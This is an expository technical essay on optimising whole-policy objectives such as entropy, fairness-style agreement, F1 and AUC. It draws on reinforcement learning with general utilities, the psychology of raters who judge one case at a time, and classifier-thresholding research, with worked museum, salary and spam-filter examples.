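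The theory is strongest when F is concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies never scores below the weighted average of their scores. The museum's score and entropy are concave, while AUC and agreement are not. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show how to maximise a concave F using any algorithm that can maximise an ordinary reward. One version of their procedure is the Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956:

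1. Compute the derivative of F at the average of all the policies so far.
2. Hold it fixed as a reward, and train a policy that maximises it.
3. Add that policy to the average, and repeat.

Suppose the museum widens its left entrance and now wants 70% of visitors there. It scores the chatbot by −(p − 0.7)², where p is the share of "left" answers. The reward for "left" is the derivative of this score, 2(0.7 − p), and the reward for "right" is 0. The first policy always answers "left", so p is 1 and the reward for "left" is −0.6. The second policy therefore always answers "right", which lowers the average share of "left" answers to 50% and raises the reward for "left" to +0.4. The third and fourth policies always answer "left", which raises the average to 67% and then 75%, so the fifth always answers "right". After ten rounds, seven policies always answer "left" and three always answer "right",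 so the average is exactly 70%.

None of the ten policies sends 70% of visitors left on its own, so the museum has to keep all ten and pick one at random for each visitor. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with suitable algorithms for the player that sets the reward and the player that trains the policy, the average falls short of the best possible score by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K over K rounds.

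At 70%, the reward for "left" is zero, the same as for "right". At any optimum that mixes answers, their rewards must be equal, because if one had a higher derivative than another, moving some probability to it would raise F. But equal rewards give every split the same average, so if the museum froze the reward there and trained a new chatbot on it, any split could result. The policy stays at 70% only because the reward changes to favour "left" when its share falls below 70% and "right" when it rises above. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some concave goals no fixed reward has the same optimum. Every reward has at least one deterministic optimum, while a goal such as maximum entropy may have none.

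A fixed reward can favor a diverse policy if it scores several answers together. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks one of several reward functions at random, each with a different best answer, and gives credit if at least one answer in a set is the best under that function. With two reward functions and two answers per set, a policy that splits 90/10 between the two best answers scores 0.59, and a 50/50 split scores 0.75, the unique maximum. With one answer per set, every split scores 0.5.

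Storing even ten copies of a large language model is impractical. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is also unnecessary with methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that trained InstructGPT. PPO takes small steps from the current policy, and each step needs only the derivative of F at that policy. The chatbot's own share of "left" answers can then move gradually towards 70%. Q-learning is harder to adapt. It estimates the long-run value of each action under the best policy using the Bellman equation, which calculates that value from the action's immediate reward and the value of what follows. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, explain that this equation fails when F is not a sum of rewards.

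The derivative also depends on how often the policy takes particular actions, and these frequencies have to be measured. The museum can estimate them from a batch of answers, although with 100 answers an estimate will typically be off by nearly five percentage points. Some goals depend on the frequency of every action in every situation, and there are far too many of these to count. Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating them directly by recasting the problem so that one side maximises and the other minimises. For larger problems, Barakat and colleagues (2025) train a second model to estimate the frequencies.

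### When the goal is not concave

Let e be the chance that Emily hears $156,000, and g the chance that Greg does. If the chatbot draws their answers independently, they agree with probability

F = e·g + (1 − e)(1 − g)

The derivative with respect to e is 2g − 1, so the reward for telling Emily $156,000 is positive when the model usually tells Greg the same figure and negative when it usually doesn't. If each of them hears $156,000 in 40% of cases, both rewards are −0.2, and training leads the model to tell both applicants $150,000. A policy-dependent reward can therefore train the model to give both applicants the same figure without anyone choosing that figure in advance, which no fixed reward could do.

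But F is not concave, so the guarantees no longer hold. Averaging policies, as Frank–Wolfe does, is wrong here because "$150,000 to both" and "$156,000 to both" each score 1, while their average scores 0.5. If e and g both start at exactly 50%, the rewards are zero and give training no direction for improvement, even though the score is only 0.5.

Training can also settle on the wrong answer. Suppose $156,000 is the better advice, so the developers add 0.1(e + g) to F. The best policy now tells both applicants $156,000 and scores 1.2. But if both chances start at 40%, the rewards are still negative (−0.1), and training ends at $150,000 for both, with a score of 1. When the two chances start equal, training reaches the better policy only if they start above 45%.

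For non-concave goals, Zahavy and colleagues obtain only upper and lower bounds on the best score. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Barakat, Fatkhullin and He, 2023) shows that about 1/ε² samples are enough to come within ε of the best score when F is concave and the model is flexible enough. Without concavity, about 1/ε³ samples guarantee only a policy at which the gradient is close to zero. Such a policy may be poor, as it is when Emily and Greg each hear $156,000 half the time.

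Milosevic and Scherf reply that training a neural network is a non-concave problem even with an ordinary reward, so developers already settle for local improvements. That is a fair description of practice, but the bad outcomes for Emily and Greg come from the goal itself and would remain even if the network could represent every policy perfectly.

The goal may also be wrong. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable goal in a given set. If the museum knew only that the right share for the left entrance was between 60% and 80%, this approach would aim for 70%, which minimises the largest possible error. One of the paper's two algorithms was tested on the safety training of a language model, where it converged as the theory predicted. For neural-network policies, the theory again guarantees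 only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero.

### Three questions

The claim that per-example feedback cannot teach a property of the whole policy combines three questions. The first is whether maximising any per-example reward yields the right policy. The second is whether that reward can stay fixed while the policy changes. The third is whether raters who see one case at a time can report that reward.

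Under a KL penalty, there exists a fixed per-example reward that produces a 50/50 split, but raters who judge only quality will not report it. The specialised model from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that learned to abstain had a per-example reward at every stage. No rater had to report that reward, but the team had to keep changing it.

Raters might even supply a changing reward if they knew how often the policy gave each answer. A rater who knew that 90% of recent answers were A could score B higher for being rare, and stop once the two were equally common. People may do something like this unprompted. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the rewards human trainers give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not just on its latest action.

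## What raters can report when they see one case at a time

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments close to the question of whether raters can report the reward that training needs. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and named a price for each, while the rest saw only one. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary, but among those who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller, undamaged dictionary. The second difference was weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce one that large about one time in ten, but chance would produce so large a reversal between the two conditions less than one time in a thousand.

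Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, while anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. A second dictionary gives them a number to compare with the first. Similarly, a rater who reads that Emily should ask for a salary of $150,000 has little idea whether that is low until they see another figure.

In another of Hsee's experiments, 112 students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered the experienced programmer more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced programmer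 and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades.

Hsee and colleagues also tested whether information can substitute for a comparison. They asked 294 students to rate the college potential of an applicant, Jane, from 0 to 10, based on her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score, and some also learned the average score or the worst and best scores.

| What students knew about the exam | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
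|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students without a reference point hardly distinguished the worst possible score from the best. Those who knew the range distinguished all four scores, even though each saw only one applicant. In another experiment, with CD players, telling participants the range of sound quality on the market removed a reversal like the one with the dictionaries.

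When raters compare two responses to the same prompt, they avoid the dictionary problem for those two responses, but they still judge Emily's prompt separately from Greg's. When raters give a single response a thumbs up or down, they judge it separately from other responses to the same prompt and from responses to other prompts.

People can notice unequal treatment in a single item if the item shows both people. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged possible settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. One gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two side by side, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, presumably because it paid them $100 more. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. They could see the inequality in a single settlement because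 it listed both payoffs, but a rater who sees only Emily's answer can't tell how Greg was treated.

### Awards that make sense one at a time

Raters who see a single case still compare it with whatever similar cases come to mind. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, studied how this affects punitive damages, the money a court makes a wrongdoer pay as punishment. They recruited 1,035 jury-eligible adults in Texas. Each judged one case and then a second from a different category, which they had to compare with the first. In one pair, the first case involved a child who was hospitalized after a safety cap failed, and the other involved a company that sold repainted cars as new.

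Across three injury cases, the median award averaged $1 million when participants judged the injury before any other case, and $2.25 million when they had just judged a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. Sunstein and colleagues explain this by analogy with size. People call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare eagles with other birds and cabins with other buildings. In the same way, a juror who sees only the injured child's case compares it with other injuries and overlooks that injuries as a class are worse than fraud.

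The experiment shows that similar people answer the same question differently when they also see a case from another category. It does not directly show anyone rejecting their own judgments, because participants did not revise their first award.

Official penalties have a similar pattern. Sunstein and colleagues list a maximum of $7,000 for a serious violation of US workplace safety rules and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. Within each agency's list, worse violations generally carry higher penalties. The mismatch between agencies appears only when someone compares their lists, which nobody seems to have done before. Sunstein and colleagues plausibly doubt that the public would approve of the mismatch, though they did not poll anyone about it.

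A chatbot's raters could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose one team grades customer-service answers for harm and another grades medical answers, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The first team might give a rude reply a 6, and the second might give a 6 to an answer that recommends the wrong dose. A reward model trained on these grades would learn that the two are equally harmful.

### What more raters would fix

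Some errors disappear with more raters. *Noise*, a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an audit in which an insurance company's underwriters priced identical policies. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The audit divides the difference between two prices by their average, so one underwriter might charge $100,000 and another $176,000. Kahneman and his coauthors also asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%.

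Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, distinguish this scatter from bias, an error that most judges share. If n raters judge a case independently and the developers average their answers, then

average squared error = bias² + noise² / n

*Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes an interview in which Kahneman expects that averaging the judgments of 12 underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. Averaging would only reduce the noise by a factor of √12, or about 3.5.

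Sibony and Sunstein split noise into three parts: some judges are harsher than others overall, the same judge varies from day to day, and judges differ over which cases deserve harshness. Asking one rater to compare two responses removes the first part without averaging, because a harsh rater is harsh on both. Reducing the other two requires averaging over more judgments.

In the salary case, averaging over more raters can make the majority votes for the two applicants differ much less often. Suppose every rater would treat Emily and Greg alike, with 60% giving both the higher figure and 40% giving both the lower one. If three raters vote on Emily's prompt and three others on Greg's, the two majorities will differ 46% of the time. With 101 raters for each prompt, they will differ about 4% of the time.

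Averaging more ratings would not remove the reversals in Hsee's experiments, because those were already differences between averages. More students would only make the measurements of those differences more precise. Averaging also would not reveal the salary gap, because raters who see no fault in Emily's answer will not report one, however many of them there are.

The raters also have to judge independently. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people first judged cases alone and then discussed them in groups of six. In 27% of cases, the group's award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had proposed beforehand.

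Sibony and Sunstein point out that an algorithm should give the same output for the same input, so an AI judge could avoid noise. Chatbots' outputs often vary, though developers can make them repeatable. But even a repeatable judge could favour Emily's prompt or Greg's every time, because the two prompts are different inputs.

### Consistent judges, inconsistent court

Majority votes can cause a problem that adding raters can't fix. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

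| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge follows the rule, but the majority finds a contract and a breach and still lets the defendant off. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they prove that the trouble extends well beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each member's judgments must be complete (for every proposition, the member accepts it or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic (the member accepts whatever follows from them). No procedure can guarantee group judgments with these same qualities while meeting three conditions:

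- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of such members' judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

In the court's table, "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" each have the support of two judges. Because the counts are equal, anonymity and systematicity require the court to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them contradicts the rule. Rejecting them does too, because completeness then requires the court to find the defendant liable with no valid contract and no breach.

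Developers who decide labels by majority vote, one example at a time, satisfy anonymity and systematicity by design. If their guidelines pass an answer only when it is both accurate and safe, and three raters vote separately on accuracy, safety and whether the answer passes, the majority can label an answer accurate and safe but still fail it.

Majority judgments can also contradict each other across prompts. Suppose one rater would give both applicants the higher figure and a second would give both the lower one. A third would give the higher figure only to Emily, to make up for the lower offers the rater expects her to get. By two to one, the raters would give Emily the higher figure and Greg the lower one, but also by two to one, they think both applicants should hear the same figure. A thousand raters of each kind would produce the same contradiction. Raters who see one prompt at a time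 are never asked whether the two figures should match.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgments, and List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside. If the three raters each name a figure instead, the averages are $154,000 for Emily and $152,000 for Greg, which reduces the gap from $6,000 to $2,000. A reward model fitted to the raters' individual choices also retains some information about how divided they were. But a policy trained to give only the top-scoring answer follows the majority in a two-to-one split, so the $6,000 gap returns.

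List and Pettit discuss several ways to avoid inconsistent majority judgments. A group can vote on the basic propositions and derive the rest, which gives up systematicity. It can restrict itself to members who can be ordered from left to right so that, for each proposition, all supporters are on one side and all opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the middle member. Raters who differ only in strictness might come close to this. A group can also require a supermajority of more than (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of propositions, which keeps the accepted judgments consistent but leaves others undecided. The threshold is two-thirds for three propositions and 99.9% for 1,000 connected labels.

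### Giving raters more to go on

Written guidelines are the usual remedy for inconsistent raters, and Sibony and Sunstein recommend them to reduce noise. They can also set how cases compare with each other if they give specific figures, such as "$150,000 for this job", instead of instructions like "give a reasonable figure". But the penalties for bird imports and workplace violations were written rules too, and each made sense to people thinking only about that category. Guidelines therefore help with consistency across cases only if the people who write them have compared the cases.

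Even an explicit formula can produce strange results. Sunstein and colleagues describe a Texas schedule that values wildlife by scoring each species on eight criteria. It puts an elk at $1 and a loggerhead turtle at $1,050.50. They still defend the schedule because the public can at least see its criteria and dispute them.

Shared reference examples help raters use a scale in the same way. Sunstein reports that people broadly agree on how outrageous an injury case is when they rate it from 0 to 6, but not on the damages. Groups that rate a case 4 might award $500,000 or $10 million. People who rate the loudness of sounds on a scale with no upper limit also disagree, but they agree much better once they share a reference sound. However, a common scale does not stop people from judging each case relative to others in its category. In the Texas jury experiment, participants also rated injury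 cases higher when they compared them with cases from another category, even on a bounded scale from 0 to 8.

Showing a rater both answers is the most direct remedy in the Emily and Greg case, since the rater would notice the $6,000 difference. Choosing which answers to compare is difficult, because a set of 1,000 prompts contains 499,500 pairs. Sunstein and colleagues reject showing comparison cases to juries because any small selection would be arbitrary and whoever chose it could push awards up or down.

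Joint judgments are better than separate ones in some cases but not all. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives an example where they are clearly better. Unless people see both packages, they tend to value ten good baseball cards more than the same ten plus three poorer ones. That is a mistake, since extra cards can hardly make a package worth less. But a chatbot's user normally reads only one answer, and a difference in tone that stands out in a comparison may not matter to them. Separate ratings may therefore be the better guide to how helpful an answer feels, even though they can't reveal unequal treatment.

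Telling raters how often the policy gives each answer might work for the same reason that the range of exam scores helped students rate Jane. But raters would still have to agree on how strongly to correct. In the 90/10 example with a weak KL penalty, a slight majority for the rarer answer was enough to even out the split, and a large majority almost eliminated the other answer. Raters who all responded sensibly to the same statistic would therefore overshoot badly, unless the developers kept updating it during training and took small enough steps for raters to change their minds in time.

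## F1 and AUC in classification research

Raters who see one case at a time can't report a reward that depends on what the policy does elsewhere, but sometimes training doesn't require them to. The clearest examples come from research on classifiers, programs that sort items into classes such as spam and ordinary mail. Developers often judge classifiers by F1 or AUC. Both measures are non-decomposable, yet labels on single messages can provide all the information that training needs.

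### One message, two right decisions

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, with recall, the share of spam that the filter flags:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A filter can have high precision but very low recall if it flags only the most blatant message of the day, or perfect recall but low precision if it flags everything. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), so it is low if either is low. It simplifies to the formula given earlier, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN can be either numbers or shares of messages.

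Suppose 1,000 messages arrive on Monday. Of these, 100 each have a 90% chance of being spam, 300 have a 40% chance, and 600 have a 5% chance, so about 240 are spam. If the filter flags only the first group, it catches 90 spam messages with 10 false alarms, and F1 is 180/340, or 0.529. If it also flags the 40% group, it catches 210 with 190 false alarms, and F1 rises to 420/640, or 0.656.

On Tuesday a spam campaign adds 400 messages to the 90% group, and the rest of the mail is the same as on Monday. Flagging only the 90% group now gives an F1 of 0.818, and flagging both groups gives 0.814. To maximize F1, the filter should therefore flag a 40% message on Monday and let an identical one through on Tuesday.

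The reason is visible in the denominator. 2TP + FP + FN is the number of flagged messages plus the number of spam messages, and the filter can't change the second number. Flagging one more message, with chance s of being spam, adds 2s to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. A fraction goes up when the ratio of these additions is greater than the fraction itself, so flagging helps if 2s is greater than the current F1. At the best policy no such change can help, which gives the rule:

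flag a message if s > (best achievable F1) / 2

The threshold that maximizes F1 is 32.8% on Monday and 40.9% on Tuesday, so a message with a score of 40% is classified as positive on Monday but not on Tuesday. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that this threshold is half the maximum achievable F1 for any classifier whose scores are accurate probabilities. Since F1 never exceeds 1, the threshold never exceeds 50%. The threshold that maximizes accuracy is always 50%, regardless of the other messages.

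Under this rule, a spam filter that can't distinguish spam from other mail should flag everything. If 1% of mail is spam and the filter gives every message the same 1% chance of being spam, the best achievable F1 is 0.0198 and the threshold is 0.99%, so every message is above it. Lipton and colleagues looked at a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 possible labels. If the system has lost the information that identifies a rare label, maximising F1 for each label separately makes it attach that label to a great many articles. They consider this far from desirable, and it is a good reason to check that F1 is really the goal before optimising it.

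### Estimate first, choose later

The simplest way to train for F1 leaves F1 out until the end. Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2018), in *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, set it out as follows:

1. Split the labelled messages into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a model to estimate each message's chance of being spam.
3. On the second part, compute F1 at every possible threshold and keep the best one.

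Labelers see the messages one at a time. Only the last step treats the messages as a group, and it reuses existing labels.

*Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) proves that no classifier has a higher F1 than the best threshold on the true probability. Any other score works as well if it ranks the messages in the same order. *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2015) shows that thresholding is also optimal for any measure that rises with the number of positives caught when the number of flagged items and the number of positives stay fixed. If a spam filter flagged a message with a 30% chance of being spam and let through one with a 60% chance, swapping them would catch more spam on average without changing the number of flagged items or positives.

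Both papers distinguish two versions of the goal. One is the F1 of a single, infinitely large test set, for which the threshold is a constant. The other is the average F1 over many test sets of a given size, for which the threshold can depend on the set. Ye and colleagues prove that the two agree in the limit of large sets, provided the mix of mail stays the same. When the mix changes, as on Tuesday, the second version has an advantage because the filter can work out a new threshold from the new probabilities without new labels. Their algorithm does this for tens of thousands of items within seconds. In their experiments, this approach did better with rare classes and in a common kind of shift between training and test data, if the probability model was good. Choosing a classifier by its F1 on the training data worked better when the model was poor.

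Training normally minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth loss that stands in for the measure developers care about. A surrogate is called consistent if minimising it with unlimited data also optimises that measure. The logistic loss is consistent when used in step 2 because minimising it recovers the true probability. The hinge loss, which support vector machines (SVMs) use, is not consistent because minimising it shows only whether the probability is above or below 50%, which doesn't help to place a threshold at 33%. The effect on F1 can be modest in practice. In one experiment in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015), an SVM came quite close to the best possible F1, though logistic regression came closer.

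Soundness also depends on the model being flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tests this on 100,000 artificial examples for which the best possible F1 is 67.5%. Without threshold adjustment, the best classifier reached 58.0%. With it, two kinds of SVM reached 67.5%, but logistic regression never got past 56.5% because the true probabilities followed a curved pattern that it could not fit. It therefore ordered the examples badly, and adjusting a threshold doesn't change the order.

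### Putting a price on mistakes

F1 can also be turned into a per-example score. Its formula can be rearranged so that F1 is at least λ exactly when

2TP − λ · (number flagged + number of spam messages) ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the left-hand side is a sum over messages. Apart from a constant, it gives each flagged spam message 2 − λ points, each flagged ordinary message −λ, and any unflagged message 0. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves that if λ is the highest achievable F1, the classifiers with the highest total score are exactly those with the highest F1.

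A fixed per-example reward can therefore have the same best policy as F1, although no such reward has an average that equals F1 for every policy. The reward doesn't rank bad policies correctly. With Monday's λ of 0.656, flagging everything gets a total reward of −176, which is worse than the 0 for flagging nothing, but its F1 is higher, at 0.387 compared with 0.

The right λ is the highest F1 the filter can reach, so developers don't know it in advance, but they can find it by repetition. On Tuesday they could start with λ at 0, which puts no penalty on false alarms, so the filter flags everything and gets an F1 of 0.6. Setting λ to 0.6 puts the threshold at 30%, and the filter now flags the 90% and 40% groups, for an F1 of 0.814. Setting λ to 0.814 raises the threshold to 40.7%, and the filter flags only the 90% group, for an F1 of 0.818. Another round gives the same result, so they stop.

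Ramaswamy and colleagues report that methods based on such cost-weighted problems are sound for F1 and other ratios of averages. Bao and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification*, object that training a new classifier in every round takes a lot of computation. Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the weights during training, while the classifier learns from one message at a time. F1 is not concave, and for non-concave goals training can generally stall at a poor policy, as it did for Emily and Greg. Here it can't, at least for linear classifiers with concave rewards in place of the raw counts, because the problem that remains once λ is fixed is an ordinary one. About 1/ε² updates are then enough to come within ε of the best value.

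Cost-weighting can also help when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. Mao and colleagues give an example with classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line. The best line for an F-measure can have a quite different direction from the line an SVM finds, and moving the threshold can't correct this because it shifts the line without rotating it. Their method has guarantees that hold for finite data and for whatever limited family of classifiers the developer uses.

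### One loss for the whole sample

A more ambitious approach is to build F1 into the loss. Joachims proposed the best-known version in 2005. As Kar and colleagues write it, with labels of +1 and −1 and f(x) as the model's score for a message, the loss is

max over ȳ of [ Σ (ȳ_i − y_i) · f(x_i) − F1(ȳ, y) ]

Here y is the list of true labels and ȳ ranges over every possible labelling of the sample. The loss is high when the model scores a labelling with a low F1 above the true one. It is convex for linear models, so it has no poor local minima, and it did well on text classification.

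Joachims's method is nonetheless unsound, because minimising its loss doesn't necessarily maximise the true measure. Bao and Sugiyama cite a 2013 proof of this by Dembczyński and colleagues. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (2021) finds that losses of this type are sound only under a restrictive condition, which most losses used in practice don't meet. Unsound methods can still work on particular data. One of the two SVMs that reached the 67.5% optimum used Joachims's method, but it needed a threshold adjustment afterwards.

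Bao and Sugiyama replace the counts in F1 with smooth losses, chosen so that the resulting ratio never exceeds the true F1. They prove that this surrogate is sound if the loss is sufficiently steeper for wrong answers than for right ones and the best value the surrogate can reach meets a certain condition. On four data sets, they compared their method with estimating probabilities and then choosing a threshold. The better version of their method scored 0.740 against 0.721 on sonar signals and 0.834 against 0.820 on diabetes, but 0.660 against 0.681 on census data. Its advantage was clearest when they cut the training data to a few hundred examples or fewer, which fits their argument that estimating probabilities well takes a lot of data.

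Fathony and Kolter (2020), in *AP-Perf*, observe that developers usually train neural networks on cross-entropy (logistic loss) and hope that this also produces a good F1 score. They instead train the classifier against an imaginary opponent that picks the labels that make F1 as low as possible while still matching summary statistics of the real data. They prove the method sound and report that it does much better than standard training on several benchmarks.

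| Method | Sound for F1? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate probabilities, then choose a threshold | Yes, if the estimates approach the true probabilities | Needs a flexible model and plenty of data |
| Solve cost-weighted problems | Yes | Needs repeated training or a price that changes during training |
| Joachims's 2005 surrogate | No | May settle on the wrong classifier even with unlimited data |
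| Bao and Sugiyama's surrogate | Yes, under conditions on the loss | Did worse than a threshold on census data |
| Fathony and Kolter's opponent | Yes | Needs a number of variables that grows with the square of the sample size |

### Why small batches mislead

Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, and maximising the average F1 across batches is a different goal from maximising F1 on all the data. The two goals would be the same for a decomposable measure, because its average over batches equals its average over all the data.

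This is clearest when each batch contains one message. F1 is 1 if the message is spam and the filter flags it, and 0 if the filter makes a mistake. If the filter lets an ordinary message through, F1 is 0/0, and the developers have to pick a value. If they pick 0, the average F1 is the share of messages that are spam and flagged, and flagging everything maximizes it. If they pick 1, the average is accuracy, and the best policy is to flag only messages with a more than 50% chance of being spam. On Monday's mail, those policies have true F1 scores of 0.387 and 0.529, and neither choice leads to the policy that scores 0.656.

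Somewhat larger batches have the same problem. In random batches of four from Tuesday's mail, if 0/0 counts as 0, the average F1 is 0.737 for flagging the 90% and 40% groups and 0.686 for flagging only the 90% group, which is the wrong order. If 0/0 counts as 1, the averages are 0.765 and 0.768, which is the right order, but the choice of policy shouldn't depend on that convention.

Averaging over more batches of the same size doesn't reduce this error, but using larger batches does. Li and Wu (2026), in *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee*, distinguish it from ordinary sampling noise because restricting an objective like F1 to a batch changes the objective. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) trains on an F1 computed from "soft" counts, in which a message can count as partly flagged, and proves that this F1 approaches the true one as the number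 of examples grows but is biased for any finite number.

Li and Wu propose calculating how the full-data objective responds to each example's output, and then updating the model on the examples in the batch. Recomputing every output for each update would be slow, so they store earlier outputs and refresh only those in the current batch. F1 requires even less storage, because its shadow reward, the value of flagging a message that has chance s of being positive, is (2s − F1) divided by the denominator of F1. Running totals of TP, FP and FN are enough to calculate it. Narasimhan and colleagues make a similar case for learning from single examples with adjustable weights. For the concave measures they study, an earlier batch method had an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Their method's bound shrinks with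 the square root for most of these measures, which reduces that to four times as much.

### AUC and pairs

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive outranks a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. It measures only the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. Developers of language models also use it to check whether a model is more confident when it is right. On Monday, the filter receives about 240 spam and 760 ordinary messages, which form about 182,400 pairs, and the best possible AUC is 0.85. Tuesday's spam campaign raises the best possible AUC to 0.91 but doesn't change the best policy, which is to rank messages by their chance of being spam.

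AUC is an average over pairs of a positive x and a negative x′, so developers can train on a loss for each pair, φ(f(x) − f(x′)). If φ is the logistic loss, this is the loss used to train reward models, except that each pair consists of two different messages instead of two responses to the same prompt. F1 can't be written as an average over pairs.

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that a pairwise loss is consistent with AUC if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss, the exponential loss e^(−t) and the squared hinge loss meet these conditions, but the ordinary hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), does not because it is not differentiable at t = 1.

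An example with three messages shows why this matters. Suppose their chances of being spam are 30%, 35% and 50%. For each pair alone, the hinge loss is lowest when the likelier message scores exactly one point higher. The three pairs can't all have that gap, since two gaps of one point add up to two. The best compromise scores the 50% message one point above the other two and gives those two the same score, so the filter can't learn which of them is likelier to be spam, however much data it has. The logistic loss avoids this conflict because its ideal gap is the difference in log-odds. The gap of 0.23 between the two lower messages and the gap of 0.62 between the two higher ones add up to the ideal gap of 0.85 between the lowest and the highest.

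Gao and Zhou also show that the hinge loss is sound if every message's chance of a positive label is either 0 or 1, but human judgments are rarely that certain.

Training a classifier for AUC doesn't require pairwise judgments, even though AUC is defined on pairs of examples. Gao and Zhou prove that a classifier trained on labels for single examples with the exponential loss also reaches the best possible AUC in the limit, and they cite similar results for the logistic loss and a broad class of other losses. This works because accurate probabilities also put the examples in the right order.

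### From spam to open-ended text

Labels on single messages are enough for F1 and AUC because labellers judge only whether each message is spam, which doesn't depend on what other mail arrives. The developer decides which messages to flag, and that decision does depend on the rest of the mail. If labellers had to judge whether the filter should flag a message, they would need to know what else had arrived, and would be in the same position as the raters at the museum.

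The same division of labour could work for a chatbot when the decision is a yes-or-no choice about an existing response. For example, raters could mark draft answers as right or wrong, a model could learn the chance that a draft is right, and the developers could choose the threshold below which the chatbot withholds a draft. An ordinary reward model wouldn't work here, because a single threshold requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and the reward model's training data doesn't make them comparable.

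The difficulty disappears when developers compute F1 separately for each response, for instance by comparing the names in an answer with those in a reference list, and then average over responses. The overall measure is then a sum over examples, so it is decomposable even though it uses F1. Ramaswamy and colleagues point this out for the similar case of items with several labels.

When F1 scores a whole list of labels, knowing the separate probability of each label may not be enough to choose the best list. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) shows that methods based on these probabilities can be unsound when the labels depend on each other. Suppose a news article has a 55% chance of being tagged "world" along with nine country names that are hard to guess, and a 45% chance of being tagged only "sport". Guessing "sport" alone gives an F1 of 1 when it is right, or 0.45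 on average. Guessing "world" alone gives 2/11 when it is right, or 0.10 on average, so "sport" is the better guess even though it is the less likely tag.

Writing a response, unlike accepting or rejecting one, also involves far too many options. Two classes need only one threshold, but more classes need more weights, and trying ten values for each of ten weights means testing ten billion combinations. Ramaswamy and colleagues replace this search with the Frank–Wolfe method, whose running time grows much more slowly, but their proof that it works covers only concave measures, and F1 is not concave. The method also needs a probability for every class. If each possible 20-word reply were a class, a vocabulary of 50,000 words would give about 10^94 classes.

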